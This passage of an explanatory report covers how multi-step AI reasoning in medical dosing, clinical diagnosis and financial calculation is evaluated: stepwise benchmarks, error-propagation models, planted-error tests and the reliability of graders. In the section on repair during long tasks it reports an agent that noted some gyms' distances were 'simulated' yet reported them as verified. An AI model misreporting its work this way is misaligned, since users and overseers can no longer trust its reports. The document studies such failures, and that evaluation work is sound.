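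The PrIME-LLM score is meant to reward balanced performance. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, and Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as evidence that accuracy hides important differences. Much of the wider spread probably comes from how the score is calculated. A model that is equally accurate in all five areas gets the square of its accuracy, so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

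The area also depends on the order of the corners. A model with 50% at two corners and 100% at the other three gets an area of 0.65 if the two weak corners are next to each other and 0.60 if they are not.

### Where medical and financial calculations go wrong

*From Scores to Steps* reports results on 940 MedCalc-Bench cases, after clinicians removed 108 faulty ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 62.7% on final answers with the 5% tolerance and 43.6% when every step had to be right. The stepwise score also used a tighter tolerance, so the drop doesn't measure how often right answers rested on wrong steps.

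The researchers then built a system that looks up the formula in a library and runs the arithmetic as code. With both tools, it got every step right in 64.7% of cases. Without the lookup, that share fell to 25.6%, and the conditional correctness of the formula step fell from 92.7% to 46.5%.

The paper's text gives that last number as 7.34%, but the table's figure of 46.5% must be right. The formula is the first step, so its conditional correctness equals one minus the share of all cases that first go wrong there. Without the lookup, 74.4% of cases failed, and 72.0% of those failures began with the formula. That is 53.5% of all cases, which leaves 46.5%. The 7.34% figure is the share of formulas that were wrong with the lookup in place.

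Removing the code instead of the lookup cut the share of fully correct cases to 53.1%. The conditional correctness of the calculation step fell from 97.8% to 76.5% with a DeepSeek model as the judge, but only from 99.0% to 96.4% with GPT-4.1. The measured benefit of the code therefore depends heavily on the judge.

Neither tool helped much with reading the notes. In tests on a small Llama model, the full system cut extraction errors by only 21%, compared with 78% for formula errors and 83% for arithmetic errors.

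Newer models do much better on the final answer. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% by putting the calculator's specification in the prompt. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V got wrong under the best prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates from this that GPT-5.2-Thinking would score 95 to 97% on the whole test, assuming that it also solves every case GLM-4.6V solved. These scores don't show how many right answers were reached through wrong steps, but they support the earlier finding that the main obstacle was remembering formulas, which developers can easily remove.

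Finding the right data is harder to fix. In Yang and colleagues' financial tests, most models scored above 70% on formulas, yet the best system reached only about 40% on final answers. The systems included agents that could search repeatedly and run code, built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Max. The researchers took 100 failures from each of three agents and identified the first error in each:

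| First error | Share of 300 failures |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong data retrieved | 50.1% |
| Critical figures missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong time period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| **All data errors** | **87.7%** |
| Formula | 8.6% |
| Calculation | 2.7% |
| Wrong quantity reported as the answer | 1.0% |

Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers supplied the formula and the raw data as a gold context for the calculation step. For indicators drawn from company accounts or economic statistics, it was generally above 80% and often close to 100%. Because the researchers supplied both, the whole gain cannot be credited to the data, but the first error was seldom in the formula.

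Technical indicators, which summarise movements in a share's price, remained difficult even when the agent was given the data, especially in the harder questions. The first-error table barely shows this weakness, because most failed cases had gone wrong before the agent had correct data to calculate with, so calculation was rarely the first error. A lender that used such a table to decide to fix its data feed could then find calculation errors as well.

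### Early and late stages of clinical reasoning

In Rao and colleagues' cases, models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis. Failure rates for the differential often exceeded 80% when any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. With partial credit, accuracy on the same questions was around 75%, according to Peter Attia MD, a health website.

These figures are compatible. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly three times out of four, independently of the others. It gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶), so its failure rate under strict scoring is 82%. Strict scoring therefore exaggerates the weakness in differential diagnosis if those questions have more options to get right. But Rao and colleagues also found that average accuracy, which gives partial credit, was lower on the differential than on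 any other type of question.

Rao and colleagues interpret the pattern as models settling too early on one answer. A safer conclusion is that a good final diagnosis in these cases is weak evidence of a good differential, because the later questions come with much more information. The study had no human comparison group. The researchers also switched off web search and any optional reasoning settings, so current systems in ordinary use may do considerably better.

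Zhao and colleagues' results don't show a simple improvement from early to late stages. They divided the interpretation of a laboratory report into six stages, and the average scores of the ten systems were:

| Stage | What a good response does | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify information | Picks out the abnormal results that matter | 0.77 |
| Calculate | Works out any index or score the case needs | 0.39 |
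| Match evidence | States the relevant rule and names its source | 0.17 |
| Apply evidence | Uses the rule to reach a judgment about this patient | 0.37 |
| Recommend | Proposes suitable next steps | 0.16 |
| Avoid critical errors | Contains none of the listed dangerous errors | 0.96 |

Every system scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, although matching comes earlier in the chain. This is partly because models had to name a source to earn the matching points but were only prompted to interpret the case. A response could use the right rule, reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Longer responses also scored higher, by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 characters, because they had more chances to meet a criterion.

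The ranking also depended on the task. All ten systems answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. On short scenarios that stated the clinical question, Baichuan-M4, a medical model, came first with 0.66 and the medical search tool OpenEvidence came seventh with 0.36. On full laboratory reports, where a system had to identify the problem itself, OpenEvidence came first with 0.45 and Baichuan-M4 second with 0.37. An overall score would therefore be of little help to a hospital choosing between the two. Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians on the same items, so it is unclear how these scores compare with physicians' performance.

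### Wrong references

All of these scores depend on correct references. For MedCalc-Bench's original answers, GPT-4 extracted many of the patient values, and short programs then calculated the answers from them. Ye and colleagues had an AI system recalculate the answers without seeing the originals, and concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a hemoglobin value as albumin. Krohn-Grimberghe found a misspelled variable name that removed the points for liver disease from every patient with the disease.

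Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases. They agreed with the original reference in 10 and with the recalculated one in 37. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues also tested four leading models, which scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. *From Scores to Steps* had removed only about 10% of the cases as faulty, so some of the errors it attributes to models may be errors in the references.

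A wrong reference does further damage if developers train a model on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model. The only difference was that one was rewarded for matching uncorrected answers and the other for matching corrected ones. The copy trained on corrected answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on the cases that physicians had checked.

### More than one valid path

Even a correct reference can be too narrow. Clinicians use more than one version of some scores, such as the MELD score for liver disease and its successor MELD 3.0, or the 2009 and 2021 versions of CKD-EPI, a formula for kidney function. Krohn-Grimberghe lists conflicts between versions among the main reasons for lost points on MedCalc-Bench. A model that recalls a valid version other than the expected one is marked wrong. The problem is worse in diagnosis, where competent doctors may order different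 tests or the same tests in a different sequence.

Graders can accept steps that are equivalent to the reference. Yang and colleagues compare formulas by mathematical meaning rather than wording, so "liabilities divided by assets" and "one minus equity divided by assets" should both pass. The judge in *From Scores to Steps* accepts any valid variant that the reference lists. These approaches work for algebraic equivalents and listed alternatives, but not for a different sound method that the reference omits.

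Test writers can also name the method in the question, as in the sodium case, or supply the formula, as Krohn-Grimberghe did. That makes the grading fair, but the question no longer tests whether the system can choose a formula. In the dosing pipeline this choice is an intermediate decision, so it would need a separate test.

Evaluators can also grade what all sound paths have in common. Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring the extracted values and the final answer separately. The patient's current creatinine is the same whichever formula uses it, so a single reference is fair for that step. Criteria for diagnosis can likewise require a system to rule out a dangerous condition without prescribing the order of tests. Such criteria can still favour local practice. Zhao and colleagues relied mostly on Chinese guidelines and acknowledge that a response following equivalent international guidance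 may not have received credit.

The objection therefore matters little for extraction, more for choosing a formula, and most for planning an investigation. Even so, an accepted alternative formula may not suit the next step. For example, drug labels still use Cockcroft–Gault, and CKD-EPI can put the same patient in a different dosing band. Graders can accept either formula when the patient's dose would be the same. If the doses differ, the clinicians who write the reference have to choose one formula and record their reason so that others can challenge it.

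## How an error travels down the chain

Once evaluators know how often each step is right, they can estimate how often the whole chain will be right. The simplest estimate assumes that every step is right with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier, and that any error makes the final result wrong. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 97% per step, a four-step dosing pipeline succeeds 89% of the time, but a 20-step chain succeeds only 54% of the time.

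Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length n at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

n ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a system to complete the whole chain half the time, the chain can have about 23 steps if each step succeeds 97% of the time, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A two-point gain in the step success rate, from 97% to 99%, therefore triples the possible length of the chain.

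### Adding repair

Systems sometimes put their own errors right. A later step may reread the chart, for example, and pick up the current weight. Let e be the chance that a step spoils a correct working state, meaning what the system currently takes to be true of the case, and let r be the chance that a step repairs a wrong one. If p(k) is the chance that the state is correct after k steps, then:

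p(k+1) = p(k)(1 − e) + (1 − p(k))r

The first term covers cases that were right and stayed right, and the second covers cases that were wrong until this step repaired them. The chance stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, at r ÷ (r + e). With e = 0.03 and r = 0.3, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or about 91%. Starting from a correct state and keeping e at 3%, the model gives:

| Repair rate per step | Correct after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
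| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 3% | 87% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 88% | 78% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

Repair hardly matters in a five-step pipeline, but it largely determines the result in a long one.

Some errors cannot be repaired, because the patient has swallowed the dose or the money has left the account. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add a state for irreversible failure. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 25% raises the share of runs that have not failed for good after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. However, the success rate no longer settles at a fixed level, and even with 25% repair, only about 10% of runs would reach step 500 without failing for good.

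### What the models leave out

Errors tend to cluster in certain cases. Suppose that steps are right 97% of the time on average, but all the errors fall in the 10% of cases with messy records, where each step is right only 70% of the time. A 20-step chain then succeeds in about 90% of cases, because the other cases have no errors. Multiplying the average pass rates would give 54%. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that each step is right given that all earlier steps were right.

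Errors can also cancel each other out. The 80-year-old in the earlier example weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 and a clearance of 42.5. If the system picks up an old weight of 66 kg and an old creatinine of 1.1, both inputs are 10% too high and the clearance still comes out at 42.5. Other errors don't change the dose, such as a rounding slip in a patient far from any cut-off. The simple model counts all these cases as failures even though the patient gets the right dose.

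Researchers have studied how errors build up by comparing success rates on short and long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute a human would need for the task explained results on research-engineering tasks. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls during a task.

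Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such comparisons cannot settle the matter. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, most of the hard tasks will have failed after 20 steps. The average risk per step among the surviving runs will have dropped from 5.5% to about 2.2%, although no task has become easier. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check. In each one, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A step's score in a short test may therefore overstate how well the same step works in a longer job.

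*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The researchers say success fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. Their description fits the first drop for most of the models, but the average then levels off, which could reflect repaired errors or a different mix of tasks.

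### Why gold context and rollout disagree

In a gold context, every step starts from correct earlier results, so the test measures e, how often a step turns a correct state into a wrong one. It can't measure r, because no step starts from a wrong state. A rollout score depends on both e and r, so two systems that each score 97% on all 20 steps in a gold context could finish the rollout at 54% and 91%.

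A gold context can also make later steps easier by supplying part of the answer, as the specialists' lists probably did in Cao and Chen's study. The gap between the two scores then reflects this help as well as the damage from the model's own errors.

The largest reported gap comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*. They split 1,238 questions from a medical exam dataset into 3,078 stepwise problems. A case might start with the patient's own account, then add the physical examination, laboratory results and a scan. At each step, the model names the disorders or body systems it suspects, and an automated judge compares them with a list that physicians wrote or checked. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's suggestions that match the list, with recall, the share of the list that the model finds:

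F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 in the gold context, at 0.72, but scored only 0.10 in the rollout. A Qwen model the researchers had trained on similar problems fell from 0.54 to 0.01. Choi and colleagues report that o3-mini never recovered in the 275 cases where it gave a wrong impression, and they call error propagation a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

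Inherited errors cannot explain most of this collapse, as the scores for each step show:

| o3-mini | Gold context | Rollout | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Step 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Step 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Step 1 has no earlier impression to inherit, because only the patient's main complaint comes before it and the dataset deliberately attaches no impression to that. The model should therefore have received the same input in both settings and scored almost the same. Something else probably changed, such as the prompt or the way a program extracted the answers. The paper's appendix describes replacing the reference impression with the model's own and using the standard judge, but it doesn't explain the drop. The further decline by step 3 is consistent with inherited errors, but the scores are so close to zero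 that it is hard to tell how much those errors contributed.

Another of the paper's experiments makes inheritance an unlikely explanation. Choi and colleagues altered the most recent earlier impression in 75 cases. The o3-mini model scored 0.67 with the correct impression, 0.65 with an unrelated diagnosis, and 0.62 with an overly specific one, the most damaging change. It still had the patient's findings and could apparently work from those. This is a milder test than a rollout, because the other earlier impressions mostly stayed correct, but a loss of 0.05 is much smaller than a loss of 0.62. The specially trained Qwen model was more sensitive to altered impressions, scoring 0.15 after an overly broad one, and training on correct earlier impressions may have taught it to rely on them.

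The claim that o3-mini never recovered seems to come from a counting error. The appendix lists 305 cases, but 305 is the number of step problems in the test set, and these come from only about 124 exam questions. The 275 wrong cases are 90% of 305, roughly the share of wrong answers one would expect at an F1 of 0.10. If the researchers counted each step problem as a separate case, no case had a later step in which the model could recover.

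Another limitation is that o3-mini dates from early 2025, and Choi and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 only in the gold context. It scored 0.53 there, mainly because it suggested many disorders that were not on the reference list. Better evidence about recent models comes from Cao and Chen's respiratory cases, where GPT-5.5 also did far worse in the rollout. Anyone comparing the two settings can first check that step 1 scores the same in both.

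### Planting errors on purpose

In an *error-injection* test, researchers introduce an error into one step and let the system continue. If they also run the same case without the error, the difference between the two results shows what the error did. Naturally occurring errors are harder to interpret because they are more common in difficult cases that might have failed anyway.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared unaltered and altered agent runs in 1,085 pairs, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In each altered run, a program changed one detail of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier or a related drug. The final result was wrong in 52.4% of unaltered runs and 74.5% of altered runs. Among pairs where every tool call in the altered run ran without an error message, the figures were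 26.3% and 71.0%.

The models got 516 of the tasks right in the clean runs, but failed 286 of these after an error was planted. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the seven models were already old and the test setup itself caused many failed calls. The design can also make a weak model look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected by the planted errors, but only because it rarely called a tool, and it failed about 95% of its tasks with or without them.

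An error is more likely to go unnoticed when it looks like a valid result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in 24 multi-step tasks, some of which used a trading interface. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so they detected wrong values less often than 58.8% suggests. Telling the models to check every result made no difference. In the loan pipeline, an agent would probably notice that the income service had timed out but could easily accept an income figure that was 40% too high.

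The wrong values did not clearly change how often the agents finished in the same state as a clean run. Even two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Some of the wrong values may also have been irrelevant to the task.

An injected error is a fair test of repair only if the system has a chance to discover it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one revealed the correct information. If someone plants a weight of 66 kg and no later document gives the true weight of 60 kg, a careful system and a careless one will both get the dose wrong. Testers should record whether the correct value appeared later and, if so, whether it appeared before the system acted.

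How a system's agents are connected can matter as much as its accuracy on clean cases. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports tests of teams of AI agents answering factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. With agents connected in a mesh, planting an error in their shared input cut accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08. With a feedback loop between agents, accuracy fell only from 0.34 to 0.28, so a developer who compared the two on clean cases would have chosen the mesh even though it was more fragile.

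Medical and financial versions of the method mostly test whether a model can spot an error in material it receives. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses copies of correct agent runs, each with one clinical error inserted. In 18 copies, researchers made a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too large or too small, and the final answer stayed the same in all 18. They also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that a judge was reacting to the danger rather than to any change. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) uses company accounts with one or more violations of accounting rules inserted. Such tests help estimate how often a later step would notice a bad input, but the system must still act on the error.

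### Repair on long tasks

The fullest evidence on natural recovery comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis by models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other families. Human annotators marked the first mistake, counting only wrong decisions that took the task off course. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%.

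That 30.5% is a rate for a whole run, while the 30% repair rate in the model above is per step. If 20 steps remained after the mistake, a repair rate of only 1.8% per step would produce the 30.5%. With e at 3%, such a chain would settle at about 38% instead of 91%. The true repair rate is probably somewhat higher, since this calculation ignores new mistakes after a repair, but these agents still seem to have fallen far short of the optimistic version of the model.

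Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Hard tasks explain some of this, because they produce strings of errors even when one error doesn't cause the next. Recovery varied with the feedback available. Software agents often missed their mistakes but recovered anyway, helped by feedback from the programs they were working on. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but tended to stay stuck. Clinical and lending systems may get little of the feedback that helped the software agents, since an order for the wrong dose can go through without an error message.

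Agents often fail to use the information that would correct them. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they typically changed the next action and kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair errors overall. The researchers also report checking only 11 of the cases by hand.

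Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors cause new ones. They gave models a table of words and numbers, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and planted wrong totals in the history. Models that answered immediately made more mistakes as the share of wrong totals rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This is good news about e, but it doesn't show that models repair earlier errors, because the test counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated the total it had. A model could pass every later turn and still finish with the wrong sum.

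Lower error rates make repair less important. In the same study, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about 99.99% accuracy per step under the simple chain model. Office work is messier than addition, but models have improved quickly there too. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that current models no longer make several of the most common errors of 2024, such as updating the wrong calendar event. They still occasionally misread data. When asked to compare two growth rates, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage with a raw value, a kind of mistake that triggers no error message.

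Evidence on deliberate self-correction is mixed. When *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed feedback on the rules they had broken, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and every other model corrected fewer than 60%. A model that corrects a larger share of its errors can still be less accurate overall. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an older comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger model only 16.7%. But GPT-3.5 had started at 66% accuracy and the stronger model at 94%, so after those corrections they would have reached about 75% and 95%.

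Review can also make correct answers wrong. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models judged whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them contained errors, and then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. A bank that added such a review to its loan pipeline and counted only the corrections would overestimate its value.

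## Reliability of automated and human step graders

Graders can pass a wrong step or reject a correct one, so a step score means little until someone has measured how often the grader makes each mistake. Similarly, a model that reviews its own work can overlook an error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Expert graders, such as doctors or loan underwriters, read the case and mark each step, usually against written definitions of what counts as an error. An automated judge receives the case, the steps and the marking instructions in a prompt, sometimes with the correct answer, and writes a label for each step. A process reward model estimates the probability that a step is correct at the end of that step, and a program converts this into "correct" or "wrong" using a cutoff, often 0.5.

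Researchers check how reliable expert graders are by having two experts label the same steps independently and measuring how often they agree. They then use the experts' labels as the correct answers when testing automated judges and process reward models. If the experts often disagree, some of the labels counted as an automated grader's mistakes will be ones that another expert would have supported.

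### Measuring a grader's mistakes

Two rates describe how a grader performs against the reference labels:

error recall = wrong steps flagged ÷ all wrong steps

false-alarm rate = correct steps flagged ÷ all correct steps

Judging a step grader requires both its error recall and its false-alarm rate, because a grader that flags every step has 100% recall and one that passes every step raises no false alarms.

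Raw agreement between two graders can also mislead. If each passes 90% of steps at random, without reading them, they will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two careless graders would score 0.

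Experts agree much less when a label requires clinical judgment. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to review 75 cases in which a small edit to a medical question had changed a model's answer. One clinician considered 13 of the changes harmful and the other considered 25 harmful, but only 10 were on both lists (κ = 0.39). Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are correct, because graders who agree may share a false assumption.

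### Planted errors in medical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on medical reasoning that contained deliberate errors. The questions came from seven medical datasets, and each question had a step-by-step solution by an expert or a language model. Language models then wrote a second version of each solution with one or more of 14 types of error. These included altering a number, inventing a test result, removing a safety check, deleting a step that later ones depend on and considering too few diagnoses. The test set has 6,500 questions, 13,000 solutions and 113,910 labelled steps.

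In one altered solution, step 5 cites a result for AFP, a protein doctors measure when they suspect certain tumours, but the question gives no such result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on this result, and the solution still reaches the right diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma.

Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. One physician annotated each case and, almost always, a different one checked it. For 1,000 cases, two physicians independently labelled the altered solutions and agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). This probably overstates how well they would have agreed if they had labelled the steps from scratch, because both saw the same proposed labels and could accept them.

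The researchers also kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 cases that failed this vote. This filter removed many of the cases where doctors and models disagreed, so the remaining ones may be easier for automated graders to assess.

Zheng and colleagues' main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. A grader that passed every step would score 38.5%. The table gives results on the altered solutions:

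| Grader | Error recall | False-alarm rate | PRMScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 4.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 25.7% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 64.0% | 27.7% | 67.8% |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 3.6% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 84.1% | 39.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 prompted judges, but a much smaller process reward model scored 11 points higher. The smaller model detected slightly fewer errors, and its advantage came entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Unlike the prompted judges, it had been trained on 6,870 questions with errors planted by the same method as those in the test.

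False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test. About a third of the steps in the altered solutions are wrong, whereas a working system should make far fewer errors. If 50 of every 1,000 steps were wrong, then at the rates in the table GPT-5.4 would flag about 40 of them along with 244 correct steps, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The trained model would flag 38 wrong steps and 46 correct ones. It would probably raise fewer false alarms than that on real work, since it raised one in only 2.0% of the solutions that had no errors.

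### Errors that graders miss

The trained model's recall varied widely by type of error. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers and 95.5% of steps that followed a misleading clue, but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as recommending a scan with contrast dye without first checking kidney function.

Graders of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested automated judges on solutions from Lightman and colleagues' labelled dataset. When the researchers deleted steps, the judges overestimated how complete the remaining reasoning was. The judges were also much worse at locating an error than at detecting that one existed.

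Training on more examples of an error can help a model detect it. Zheng and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, with and without the solutions that contained missing safety checks. Including those solutions raised recall for that error by 20 percentage points. The gain for missing prerequisites was only 7 points. In both comparisons, the share of correct solutions with a false alarm also rose by 1 to 2 points.

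Physicians' review of the training labels was also worthwhile. Without it, average error recall fell from 76.7% to 70.1%, and the share of correct solutions that triggered a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

A more basic concern is that the trained model may not check the reasoning against the patient. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same dataset and left the solution unchanged. The model gave about 97% of steps the same label as before. Some errors, such as a contradiction between two steps, are errors for any patient. But many solutions now cited findings that the new patient did not have, which a careful grader should have flagged.

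The model seems to judge mostly by the solution's own text. This casts doubt on its 86.4% recall for invented information, because a grader should need the question to know that a test result is invented. Planted errors may be recognizable from their wording. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple word-based classifier on individual steps, without the question or the other steps. Given one wrong and one correct step, it would rank the wrong one as more suspicious about 75% of the time. Graders may therefore do worse on errors that a system makes by itself than on planted ones.

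A process reward model may not work outside its own field. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the best mathematical model caught only 31.7% of the medical errors. Before using a grader trained on medicine or mathematics, a lender would need to test it on labelled loan applications.

### Grading what agents do

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains naturally occurring errors from 1,000 trajectories of agents that searched the web, called software tools or dealt with customers. Human annotators labelled 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable attempts that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address when the site is down.

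Under one grading rule, once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated task. *From Scores to Steps* instead judges each calculation on its own inputs, so error rates from the two methods are not comparable.

Two annotators, who could consult labels from three language models, labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). To test the influence of the models' labels, Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 trajectories without them. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The models' labels may therefore have raised agreement a little, but the annotators did not simply copy them, since the final labels matched each model's on only 67 to 72% of steps.

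The best of 20 automated judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of trajectories. The judges tended to approve steps and often labelled neutral ones as helpful. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step may become clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

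They also found a problem with comparing agents by their share of correct steps. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks and so had less chance to make errors. Suppose a loan application requires ten steps. An agent that does two correctly and stops scores 100%, while one that does all ten and gets nine right scores 90%. Dividing the correct steps by the ten required steps instead gives 20% and 90%.

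### Real cases and fluent explanations

Judges were also too lenient on real medical cases. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small model recommended the next step for 40 children with urological problems. Two physicians labelled the 305 statements in its reasoning. A statement counted as problematic if it was wrong, partly true or inconclusive. GPT-5.4-mini caught 43% of the problematic statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 41%, and the weakest judge, Qwen3-30B, caught 4%.

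These rates are far below the 79 to 83% that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on planted errors. The judges here were smaller versions, and partly true statements are harder to recognise than a reversed fact or an altered number. Automated judges can also be too strict. On MedPRMBench, several leading ones rejected more than a quarter of the correct steps. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published error rate and would have to measure its chosen judge's error rate on its own cases.

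Kohli and colleagues tried a different method, in which a model decides only whether some statements support another and a program then traces each statement back to the facts of the case. With its best settings, the method caught 64% of the problematic statements and scored slightly higher than any of the automated judges on the researchers' combined measure. But it also flagged nearly half of the good statements, while Claude flagged only 10%, so a flag from Claude was much better evidence of a problem.

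Good writing may explain some of this leniency. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more of the diagnostic clues each time. GPT-4o-mini and a small medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, diagnosed every version. Two doctors and two senior medical interns scored the results from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including diagnostic precision and communication, for a total of 5,600 scores. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the full cases to 32.5% on the versions with the fewest clues. On those versions, its diagnostic precision averaged 0.45, but its communication score was still 0.88.

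The researchers then gave four automated judges 142 outputs that the experts had scored at 0.25 or less. Although the judges also received the correct diagnosis, they scored many of these outputs at 0.75 or more:

| Judge | Failures it passed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 100% |

All four judges are small models from 2024 or early 2025, so current judges would probably pass fewer. The experts could have given low scores for any of the seven qualities, so some of the 142 outputs may have contained correct diagnoses.

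In one case, HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond it. Automated judges gave the diagnosis full marks, while the experts gave it zero. For 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong diagnoses, the correct one appeared in its reasoning. A judge that looks for the correct diagnosis anywhere in the text may credit a possibility that the model considered and then dropped.

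### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

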